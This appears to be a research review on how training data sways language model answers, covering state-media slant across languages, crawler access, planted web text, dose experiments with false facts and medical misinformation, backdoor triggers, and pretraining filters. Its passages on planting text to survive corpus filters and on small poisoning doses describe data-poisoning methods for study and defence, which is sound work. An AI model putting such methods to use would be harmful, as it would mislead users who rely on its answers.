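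The result held up when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but it may overstate the effect in a commercial model. The researchers trained the copies on the Chinese articles last, and text that comes late in training tends to influence a model more. Commercial developers also mix such articles with a vast amount of other text. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so developers who do more of their post-training in Chinese might see a smaller effect.

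The extra training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and less in English. Waight and colleagues could use this difference to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training they couldn't change. If a model has learned from state-coordinated media, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

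### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered political questions in both languages. The researchers translated answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which prompt language had produced each answer, then chose the answer more favourable to the country or leader in question. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

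Waight and colleagues then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favorable to China in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The effect was stronger in the larger models, as one would expect if they absorb more of their training text. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

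These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much. A small difference in tone that appeared every time would produce a score of 100%. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

Researchers' invented questions might differ from those people ask chatbots, so the fifth study used real ones. It took 822 prompts about Xi or the Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half asked for help producing text such as school essays, and 30% asked for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot.

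The difference between languages could have causes other than state media. People in many countries write more warmly about their own, and Chinese writing might favour China for the same reason. The control questions rule out models simply being more positive about everything in Chinese, but not ordinary national sentiment. Ruling that out depends on the third study's comparison of scripted and unscripted news.

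### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, 4,941 questions in all, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

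In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to favour the government more in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so these languages don't make models more favourable to governments in general.

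This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom may, for instance, have less independent text online because fewer people there can afford to produce it. Waight and colleagues argue that no single study is decisive but that media control best explains the results of all six. That seems reasonable, since the open corpus shows that the text is available, the memorisation tests show that commercial models were probably trained on it, and the Llama experiment shows that such text can shift answers. The size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown, because nobody outside the companies can train a version without the state-coordinated text and compare its answers.

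The correlation also can't separate the effect of governments publishing favourable text from the effect of their censoring critical text. A developer can filter out the favourable text, but filtering can't restore articles that a censor deleted or that journalists were afraid to write.

The audits used models from 2023 to early 2025. The companion website for *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports replications on models that were current when the paper appeared in 2026. All of them still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models had also memorised much more. They completed state-coordinated phrases far more often than the older models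 had, and still at least as often as phrases from the general web.

### Slant and falsehood

None of the six studies counted false statements. The judges chose which answer was more favourable to a government, and that answer was not necessarily the less accurate one. One of the passages that GPT-4 had memorised correctly reports that China's central bank cut its benchmark interest rates in May 2015.

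In the Llama experiment, slant and factual error sometimes came from different copies of the model. When Waight and colleagues asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on scripted news praised the government's commitment to a "fair, open, and transparent" process. The copy trained on ordinary web pages described China's electoral system as multi-party, which is a plainer factual mistake.

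A filter built on fact-checks would let most state-coordinated text through, because much of it consists of true reports, slogans and one-sided judgements that no fact-checker would rate. Such text can still mislead by what it leaves out. Someone who reads it in a government newspaper can allow for the source, but someone who gets it through a chatbot usually can't, which is why Waight and colleagues compare the process to laundering.

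As with the bushfire posts, labelling the text seems better than deleting it. But labelling its origin is hard because, as the 12% figure shows, the web address usually doesn't reveal that the state wrote it. A developer would have to trace the text itself, using a set of reference articles for each government.

Waight and colleagues also looked at 41 vaccination schedules from around the world and concluded that public health agencies can influence models in a similar way to state media. If so, the same properties that make state media influential might help an institution that consistently publishes accurate text to improve answers in the language it publishes in, especially if that language has little other material.

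### Which publishers let crawlers in

The supply of text also depends on what publishers allow developers to collect. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages) not to copy its pages. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally comply.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the files of 3,369 reputable news sites with those of 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They also sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which sites blocked them.

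| Measure | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| File bars at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| File bars OpenAI's GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| File bars Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Site refuses requests from "Anthropic-AI" | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Site refuses requests from "ClaudeBot" | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites whose files barred an AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity explains only part of the difference, since reputable sites outside the most visited ten thousand or so still barred crawlers more often than misinformation sites did.

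The last row of the table shows that misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot's requests about as often as reputable sites did, although hardly any misinformation sites disallowed the crawler in their robots.txt files. A study of robots.txt alone would therefore exaggerate how open these sites are.

The percentages also don't measure shares of what models learn. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had no access to any company's training data and didn't check what the crawlers actually collected. A newspaper that bars a developer's crawlers may still license its archive to that developer, and its articles from before the ban remain in older releases of Common Crawl. Developers who can't afford licences and rely on the open web are the most likely to lose out.

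Waight and colleagues observe that state-owned outlets often don't charge readers, partly because they don't depend on readers' money, so their text stays easy to collect while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been largely an unintended result of efforts to persuade people, but that could change. Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data. A developer abroad who accepted such data would at least know where it came from, which isn't possible for most of the matches in CulturaX.

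### Planted text and the filters it has to pass

Someone could also put text on the web hoping that a future model will learn from it. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that such text ends up in training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances that the text gets onto a page, that a crawler captures it, and that it passes a developer's filters.

One way of planting text on other people's pages got text into about 0.13% of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3 (0.067%). Dolma 3's filters include blocklists of web addresses, checks for repetition and odd formatting, and a quality classifier. Together they removed about 94% of the pages with planted text that reached them. They also removed almost as large a share of comparable pages with their original text, so they were discarding low-quality pages in general and could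 barely recognise the planted text. Another way of planting text failed completely because the crawler never captured the text.

The 0.13% is an estimate of what a determined campaign could achieve, not a measurement of how much planted text existing corpora contain. Graf and colleagues simulated the process to avoid harming real websites, which may have defences that the simulation left out. They also tested only one set of filters, and companies with private corpora may filter more strictly or collect different pages.

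Text that survives the filters doesn't necessarily affect the finished assistant. Graf and colleagues trained small models on corpora containing planted text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the corpus, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without it. After post-training on ordinary examples, the difference was under 3 points. More of the effect remained in their smallest model.

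This looks inconsistent with the Llama experiment, where the slant was still strong after post-training. However, Waight and colleagues gave their model nothing but Chinese articles during the extra training, whereas Graf and colleagues mixed a very small amount of planted text into an entire pretraining run. The measures also differed, since one team compared written answers and the other compared the probabilities of two fixed sentences. Graf and colleagues' results don't establish that the fading continues in commercial models, which are far larger than any they trained.

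The filters are weak partly because they score each page as a whole, so a planted passage can enter the corpus inside a respectable article. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate text by a page's owner from text added by others, and compare copies of the same page over time to find additions. For either step, developers would need to record where each passage came from, which a domain list can't show.

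## Training on known falsehoods to see what models repeat

Searching a corpus can show that it contains false text, but not how much of that text reaches a model's answers. To measure this, researchers choose claims they know to be wrong, write or collect documents that assert them, and train a model on a set number or share of these documents, called the dose. They also train a matched control model on true or neutral statements, and ask both models the same questions.

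Extra training tends to make a model forget other things even when the training text is true, so measuring the damage done by falsehoods requires a control model trained on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on statements that the capital of Spain is Beijing, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.4% to 73.0%. A copy trained on the true capital fell to 73.3%, so almost all of the loss came from the extra training itself. They also trained Llama 3.1 on false capitals and asked it 768 questions that required the answer A or B. It gave unusable replies to 648 of them. The copy trained on true capitals did worse, repeating the same background passage in reply to all 768.

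### Medical misinformation in The Pile

Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They used The Pile, an open corpus that many developers have trained on and includes good medical sources. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles with AI in 24 hours. TechSpot reports that they worked on three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

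The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words), or one million of 100 billion, with vaccine misinformation, which took only 2,000 articles. Reviewers with clinical training, who didn't know which model had written each passage, judged whether the output could harm patients, and they found that harmful content rose by 4.8%.

That rise is modest, and it might be smaller for ordinary patients' questions, since *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the test prompts as adversarial. The 2,000 articles were a strikingly small share of the whole corpus, only 0.001%. But most of The Pile has nothing to do with vaccines, so the articles must have made up a much larger share of the training text on that subject.

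The altered models scored as well as before on standard benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, says that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect the problem. An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu helps explain why. They trained a model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body (it is on the left), and the model then preferred the wrong answer on all 12 of their test questions about its position. Only six of the 14,042 questions in MMLU mention the spleen, and the model correctly answered the only two that ask where it is. Its overall score was 0.2 percentage points below its matched control's, a difference that could easily be chance. A good benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a corpus is free of falsehoods on any particular subject.

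Alber and colleagues also built a tool that checks the medical claims in models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relations between concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. The tool flags claims that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the altered models. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The tool works with any model, runs on an ordinary computer and doesn't need access to the training data. But it covers only the kinds of fact in the graph, and someone has to keep the graph correct and up to date.

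### Raising the share of false statements

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested much larger doses. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and continued pretraining them on passages about 52 well-known facts. Each false passage gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "okapi" for the striped animal related to horses. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. False passages made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text.

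The paper's two versions report very different numbers. In the 2025 version, models gave the false answer 21–28% of the time when 10% of the text was false, mostly over 60% when half was, and 79–91% at the two highest shares. In the February 2026 revision, the corresponding figures are 5–9%, 27–33% and over 55%. False answers increase steeply with the share of false text in both versions, but a 10% share looks much less harmful in the revision.

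Churina and colleagues also measured how strongly a model favoured either answer, by subtracting its score for the first token of the false answer from its score for the first token of the correct one. A positive result means the model favoured the correct answer. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on purely false text, the average fell from about +0.5 early in training to −7.3 by the end. With half the text false it ended at −1.5, and with a tenth false it stayed clearly positive. The results varied widely between facts, and even training on purely false text didn't change every answer.

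The form of the question also affected whether a model repeated a falsehood. When asked the name for a hockey puck, a model gave the false answer "ball" to a fill-in-the-blank prompt after training on text that was 10% false, but gave it to a direct question only when all of the text was false. TruthfulQA scores barely changed. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% before training and averaged between 23.6% and 25.5% afterward, depending on the share of false text.

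They attribute a large fall on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to the false text, but their own control makes this doubtful. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 0.529 and averaged 0.12 to 0.16 lower after training on the mixtures. A copy trained only on clean text also seems to have lost 0.15 to 0.17 by the later stages, so the extra training could explain the whole fall.

Churina and colleagues leave open whether training on true text would remove the false answers. A workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data as something to measure, but gives no result. The longer paper tests a different kind of reversal, in which the researchers copied internal activity from an earlier version of the model into the altered one. This worked at best 56.8% of the time. The result suggests that the altered model retained some trace of the correct answers, but a developer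 could use this method as a repair only if they already had an unaltered model.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu's game about capital cities tests what happens when a task depends on a false fact. A fixed program uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight cities. Each board of eight includes the true capital and the false one from training, and the program asks seven questions per board. Every city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions. The program chooses the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so it still finds the right city if one answer is wrong.

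The direct test, which is simpler, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the true and the false capital as the end of a sentence. Even if the false capital is more probable, the model might not write it when answering freely, because a third continuation could be more likely than either.

These are the results after training on 1,000 false statements per country, or on 1,000 true ones for the control:

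| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test | False city chosen in game: control | False city chosen in game: false training | True city chosen in game: control | True city chosen in game: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
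| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The game allows for some wrong answers, which explains part of the gap between its results and those of the direct test. For the false capital to win, the model must answer wrongly at least three of the four questions that separate the false capital from the true one, or two if the tie-break favours the false capital. But the gap also appears in single questions. After false training, the smallest model favoured the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards, far below the 100% in the direct test. After true training, the figure was 27–29%.

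Gemma chose the false city 10.3 points more often than its control did, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, so counting only choices of the false city would understate the damage. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can choose a third city that never appeared in the false statements.

A model can also pass the direct test and still do worse in the game. At half the dose, the two smallest models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, these apparently unaffected facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true city to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed from each other in this way in only about three games. The false training had nearly eliminated the smallest model's preference for the true capitals without reversing it, a change that a pass-or-fail test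 can't detect.

### What the bushfire posts taught

The capital statements are artificial, so the bushfire posts are a useful check with misinformation that people really shared. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, far more often than the controls did. The misinformation made up 100 passages, or 1.76% of the training tokens. The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix with the training details lists Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

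Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the posts' figure of 183 arrests for arson. Others gave the number as 13 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore miss more than half of the false claims. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. They wrote passages in which either 24 or 183 people were charged over alleged deliberately lit fires or arrested for arson.

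| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people, charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row had only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs. The word "arrested" produced the false story even without the inflated number. This matters for curation because a number is much easier to check automatically than the description around it.

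True text didn't reliably produce true answers either. Models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false ones (17). Models trained on neutral text did so in only 2, mainly because they seldom gave a figure. Models trained on the corrected posts usually learned that police had brought charges, but they often gave the number charged as 14 instead of 24. For these small models, correcting the documents removed most instances of one specific falsehood, but they still recalled details poorly.

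The models also kept giving inflated figures after they had mostly stopped repeating the exact false number. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure is 24. As training on the false posts continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because many replies changed to 133. Some of this increase was unrelated to the posts, since wrong results also rose from 55 to 68 after neutral training.

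### Training on the truth afterwards

In the capital experiments, further training on text that left out the affected countries did not correct models that had already learned a false capital. After this training, the models began their answers with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true capitals worked much better in the direct test. After this training, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But in the game, they chose the true city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cards at random. Models that had never trained on false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training.

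The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards and answered yes-or-no questions at close to chance, so the old falsehoods had not simply survived the correction. Before the correction, the same models had still chosen the true city in 81–94% of games. The collapse came from correcting a model with that particular history, and Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the mechanism.

The 10.8% result comes from one small model and one type of fact, with three training runs, so it doesn't establish a general law about corrections. Tian and Rizoiu began with nine combinations of a model and a type of fact, but six failed the entry test before any false training. In two of the others, some of the control models also lost their ability to play the game after the extra training. When the researchers added the false capitals beside true statements instead of replacing those statements,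 game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the controls. The web is more like this second case, since pages with the correct capital of France don't disappear when someone publishes a wrong one.

Including the correct information in the prompt worked better in the bushfire case. When the prompt explained how the charges differed from the wider police action, none of 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave a wrong number.

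### The number of false documents or their share

The number of false articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment might matter more than their percentage of the corpus, though the result is often summarised by the percentage. If 2,000 false articles have the same effect in a corpus of any size, a larger corpus offers no protection and a curator has to find nearly all of them. If the effect depends on their share of the corpus, adding good text could weaken it.

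The best evidence that the number of samples matters comes from hidden triggers, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave when it meets a particular cue. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* summarises research in which 100 to 500 samples were enough to do this, regardless of the size of the dataset. This doesn't carry over easily to ordinary false claims, because many accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines, while nothing else in the corpus is likely to contradict what a secret cue means.

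The same number of plain false claims can have very different effects. Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models trained on 465 true statements about each capital as well as the false ones. With 500 false statements, they preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000 they preferred it in all of them. In separate runs, where the new training text had no true statements about the affected capitals, 128 false ones were enough to make Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 prefer every false capital. These runs also used larger models and different training settings, so the lack of true statements is only one possible reason for the difference. Still, the results fit the idea that the effect depends on the balance between false and true statements about the same fact.

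The plausibility of a false claim also affects how easily models learn it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues trained models on between 500 and 40,000 artificial documents that asserted false facts. The facts typically took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though the most outlandish ones needed more. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents more often, keeping the total amount of training fixed, the plausible facts took hold just as well, but the outlandish ones did not. A few much-copied pages may therefore be enough to teach a model a believable falsehood.

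For ordinary false claims, none of these experiments varies the number of false documents independently of their share of the training text. Churina and colleagues kept the length of training almost constant, so a higher share always meant more false text. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, raising the number of false statements from 500 to 1,000 per country also raised their share of the training tokens from about 21% to 35%. A proper test would hold the number of false documents fixed while varying the amount of unrelated text, and then separately vary the amount of true text on the same subject.

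Until someone does this, the share of false pages within a subject seems a better guide than their share of the whole corpus. By that measure, a few false pages hardly matter for a widely covered subject like the capital of France, but they could be all of a model's training data about a made-up eye disease.

### From small models to the web

Most of these experiments probably exaggerate the effect the same false text would have if it appeared on the web. They use very concentrated doses, and many add the false text at the end of training, as the Llama 2 experiment on Chinese state media did. Alber and colleagues used a dose far closer to what could occur in a real corpus, and they measured a much smaller effect than the capital experiments did.

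The models are also small, and it isn't clear whether larger ones would be more or less affected. In the 2025 version of *Layer of Truth*, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the most false answers at the highest shares, while the 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant. In the capital game, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was by far the most affected of its family, but Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, was affected more than several smaller models. Commercial models are much larger than any of these and go through more post-training. When Graf and colleagues planted text in a pretraining corpus, ordinary post-training removed most of its effect on their largest model.

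Web text also contains clues about reliability that the experiments mostly leave out. False claims may be written in a certain style or appear on pages with other false claims, and a model could learn to treat such pages as a separate kind of text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence of clustering in news articles. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" 0.09% of the time, compared with about 0.04% expected if false statements were scattered at random. This is weak evidence about misinformation, because labels of this type generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" events may be ones that the article correctly denies.

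The capital statements gave a model little chance to use such clues, because the true and false versions had the same wording. Churina and colleagues removed another clue by writing some of their false passages in an academic style. Rebuttals are also missing, whereas many web pages repeat a false claim to reject it. The effect of adding such corrections is a separate question.

In other ways, the experiments may be too optimistic. A popular misconception can appear on far more than 2,000 pages, in many forms and over many years. Some misconceptions have few rebuttals, especially in languages with little reliable text. The bushfire results suggest that a model can absorb a misleading description without absorbing its details. Such descriptions are common in real misinformation but almost absent from lists of false capitals.

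## Filtering training data

If false documents can change a model's answers, an obvious response is to delete them before training. A developer then has to decide whether to assess sites, pages or single claims, what kind of software to use, what level of confidence to require before rejecting text, and whether to remove rejected text or only give it less weight.

### Sites, pages or claims

Site filters take little compute, but they miss text that has spread to other sites. In CulturaX, a list of known government and news sites would have caught only 12% of the Chinese state-coordinated text. A page filter can catch a copied article on any site, but it will usually miss a false paragraph in an otherwise good article.

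A claim filter would cut out only the false sentences. It would have to split a page into claims, check each one, and work out whether the page asserts or rejects it. The sentence "vaccines cause autism" appears both on pages that promote the claim and on pages that refute it, and cutting it from a refutation would leave the rebuttal without the claim it answers. Developers can also judge both whole sources and single documents, as China's rules require.

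### What classifiers learn to prefer

Many developers already run a quality classifier over web pages, which might also remove misinformation. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by rebuilding the filter for GPT-3 from OpenAI's description. The classifier learns to use words and short phrases to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl.

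Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas also tended to score higher. On professional news, the filter's scores didn't correspond to ratings of how factual the outlets were. This is unsurprising, since the filter's training examples didn't indicate which statements were true.

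Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied a similar classifier, which Google had used for two of its models, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. The classifier gave its highest scores to Wikipedia and books, and some of its lowest to academic writing and medical papers. The researchers warn that strict filters of this kind may exclude a lot of useful specialist web text, which would include text that contradicts false medical claims.

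Other classifiers score pages for educational value, but a clear, well-organized page can still be wrong. A 1970 textbook that blames ulcers on stress would probably score well, and so would a well-written introduction to astrology.

A developer could instead train a classifier on reliability itself. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small language model that scores statements from 0.1 to 1.0, with instructions to consider factual accuracy, logical coherence and whether the evidence is transparent. The test articles came from sources absent from the training data, which is the right way to test such a classifier because it can't do well just by memorizing which sites are good. Even so, a small model can probably detect a lack of cited evidence more easily than invented evidence.

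Cost also limits the choice of classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers for finding information about weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, got the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

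When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working. A model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from their test documents, which Sonnet had written. A misinformation filter that does well on invented examples could fail in the same way.

### Setting the threshold

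Most classifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to reject a document. Suppose a corpus has one million documents and 1% of them are false. The filter catches 90% of the false documents and wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones:

- false documents removed: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000, which leaves 1,000
- sound documents removed: 5% of 990,000 = 49,500, which leaves 940,500
- false share of what remains: 1,000 / 941,500 ≈ 0.11%

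The filter has cut the share of false documents by almost nine-tenths, but it has removed 5.5 sound documents for every false one, because sound documents are so much more common. If only 0.1% of the corpus were false, the same filter would remove about 55 sound documents for every false one.

A higher threshold keeps more sound text but misses more falsehoods. The developer can also down-weight suspicious documents, so that they appear less often in training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes weighting whole sources. Its developers repeated a collection of open-access books six times in their training mix, but included only a quarter of the text from the Biodiversity Heritage Library. They had judged the sources by training a small model on each one and comparing the models' scores on standard tasks, which again measures usefulness and not truth.

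Here is how the options compare in the imaginary corpus. The figures for the higher threshold are also invented.

| Treatment | False documents left | Sound documents left | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.00% |
| Drop everything the filter flags | 1,000 | 940,500 | 0.11% |
| Higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly removes 0.5% | 4,000 | 985,050 | 0.40% |
| Keep a random tenth of what the first filter flags | 1,900 | 945,450 | 0.20% |

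This doesn't show that false answers would fall in proportion. The remaining 0.11% is about a hundred times the share of vaccine misinformation that Alber and colleagues used, though theirs was a share of tokens and all on one subject. The training experiments suggest that the balance of false and true text within a subject matters most. If so, an average over the whole corpus can hide a subject on which filtering failed.

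Filtering increases the false share of the text on a subject whenever it removes a larger fraction of the sound text than of the false text. Suppose a subject has 200 false documents and 800 sound ones. The false ones imitate journal articles, so the filter catches only 30% of them. Many of the sound ones quote the false claim to reject it, and the filter removes 40% of all the sound documents. That leaves 140 false documents and 480 sound ones, which raises the false share from 20% to about 23%. A developer should therefore measure a filter's errors separately for the subjects that attract misinformation, and check how it treats refutations.

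### TildeOpen and Russian state propaganda

At least one team has filtered state propaganda out of the training data for a large model. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an open model with 30 billion parameters that the language technology company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. As far as they know, nobody had filtered training data this way before.

They first removed pages in every language from blacklisted domains, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The blacklists also covered the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers.

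The remaining Russian text still contained propaganda against Ukraine and strong hostility to the West, so the researchers sorted it into 200 clusters with a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues regard complying with the EU restrictions as a legal obligation. They chose to add the topic filter themselves, and they defend it by citing Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can be imprisoned for up to 15 years, and the state also restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to give the one permitted view, whereas text in the corpus's other languages comes from countries where people can disagree in public.

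This is a reasonable response to censorship, but a topic filter would delete an exiled newspaper's accurate report on the war along with a ministry's false one. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They don't discuss the risk that, if some propaganda about the war ended up in clusters with harmless keywords, it could now make up most of the Russian text the model has seen on the subject.

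No one knows whether the filter improved any answers, because the developers didn't run an ablation, which means training the model again without the filter and comparing the two. They say this would have taken too much computing power. They also ran no bias evaluation, because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A first step that needs little computing power would be to ask the finished model the same political questions in Russian and in other languages, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese, though this couldn't isolate the filter's effect.

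### What toxicity filters remove

Researchers have more experience with filtering for toxicity, which covers insults, threats and obscenity. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, sources and filtering. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. Scores on question-answering tests fell by 2.7% on average when the filter removed 39% of the corpus, although having less training text may explain some of the drop.

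Removing the 9% of documents with the worst quality scores raised question-answering scores by 2.5%, but the quality-filtered models wrote more toxic text. One reason may be that books, which the classifier rated highly, contain a lot of profanity and sex. The experiments show that a filter can improve one property of a model and damage another, but they used models that are small by current standards and didn't test whether filtering reduced misconceptions.

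Filters also differ widely in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters, five for harmful language and two for quality, on passages from Common Crawl that mentioned identifiable people. One toxicity classifier flagged 459 sentences and another flagged 2,649. A third classifier agreed with only 35.8% of the second one's choices. The quality filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the harm filters flagged.

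For each of the five harm filters, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women, though sometimes by a tiny margin. The strictest word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of this text may have deserved removal, since the Western women filtered out most often were pornographic actors. But a misinformation filter could have a similar side effect. If many false claims concern autism, for example, a careless filter might remove much of what autistic people have written about their own lives.

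Outsiders can seldom check for such effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not describe any filtering of harmful content from pretraining data.

### Filtering out knowledge about weapons

The most encouraging results come from attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered text, and the other from the same number of documents, none of which their classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

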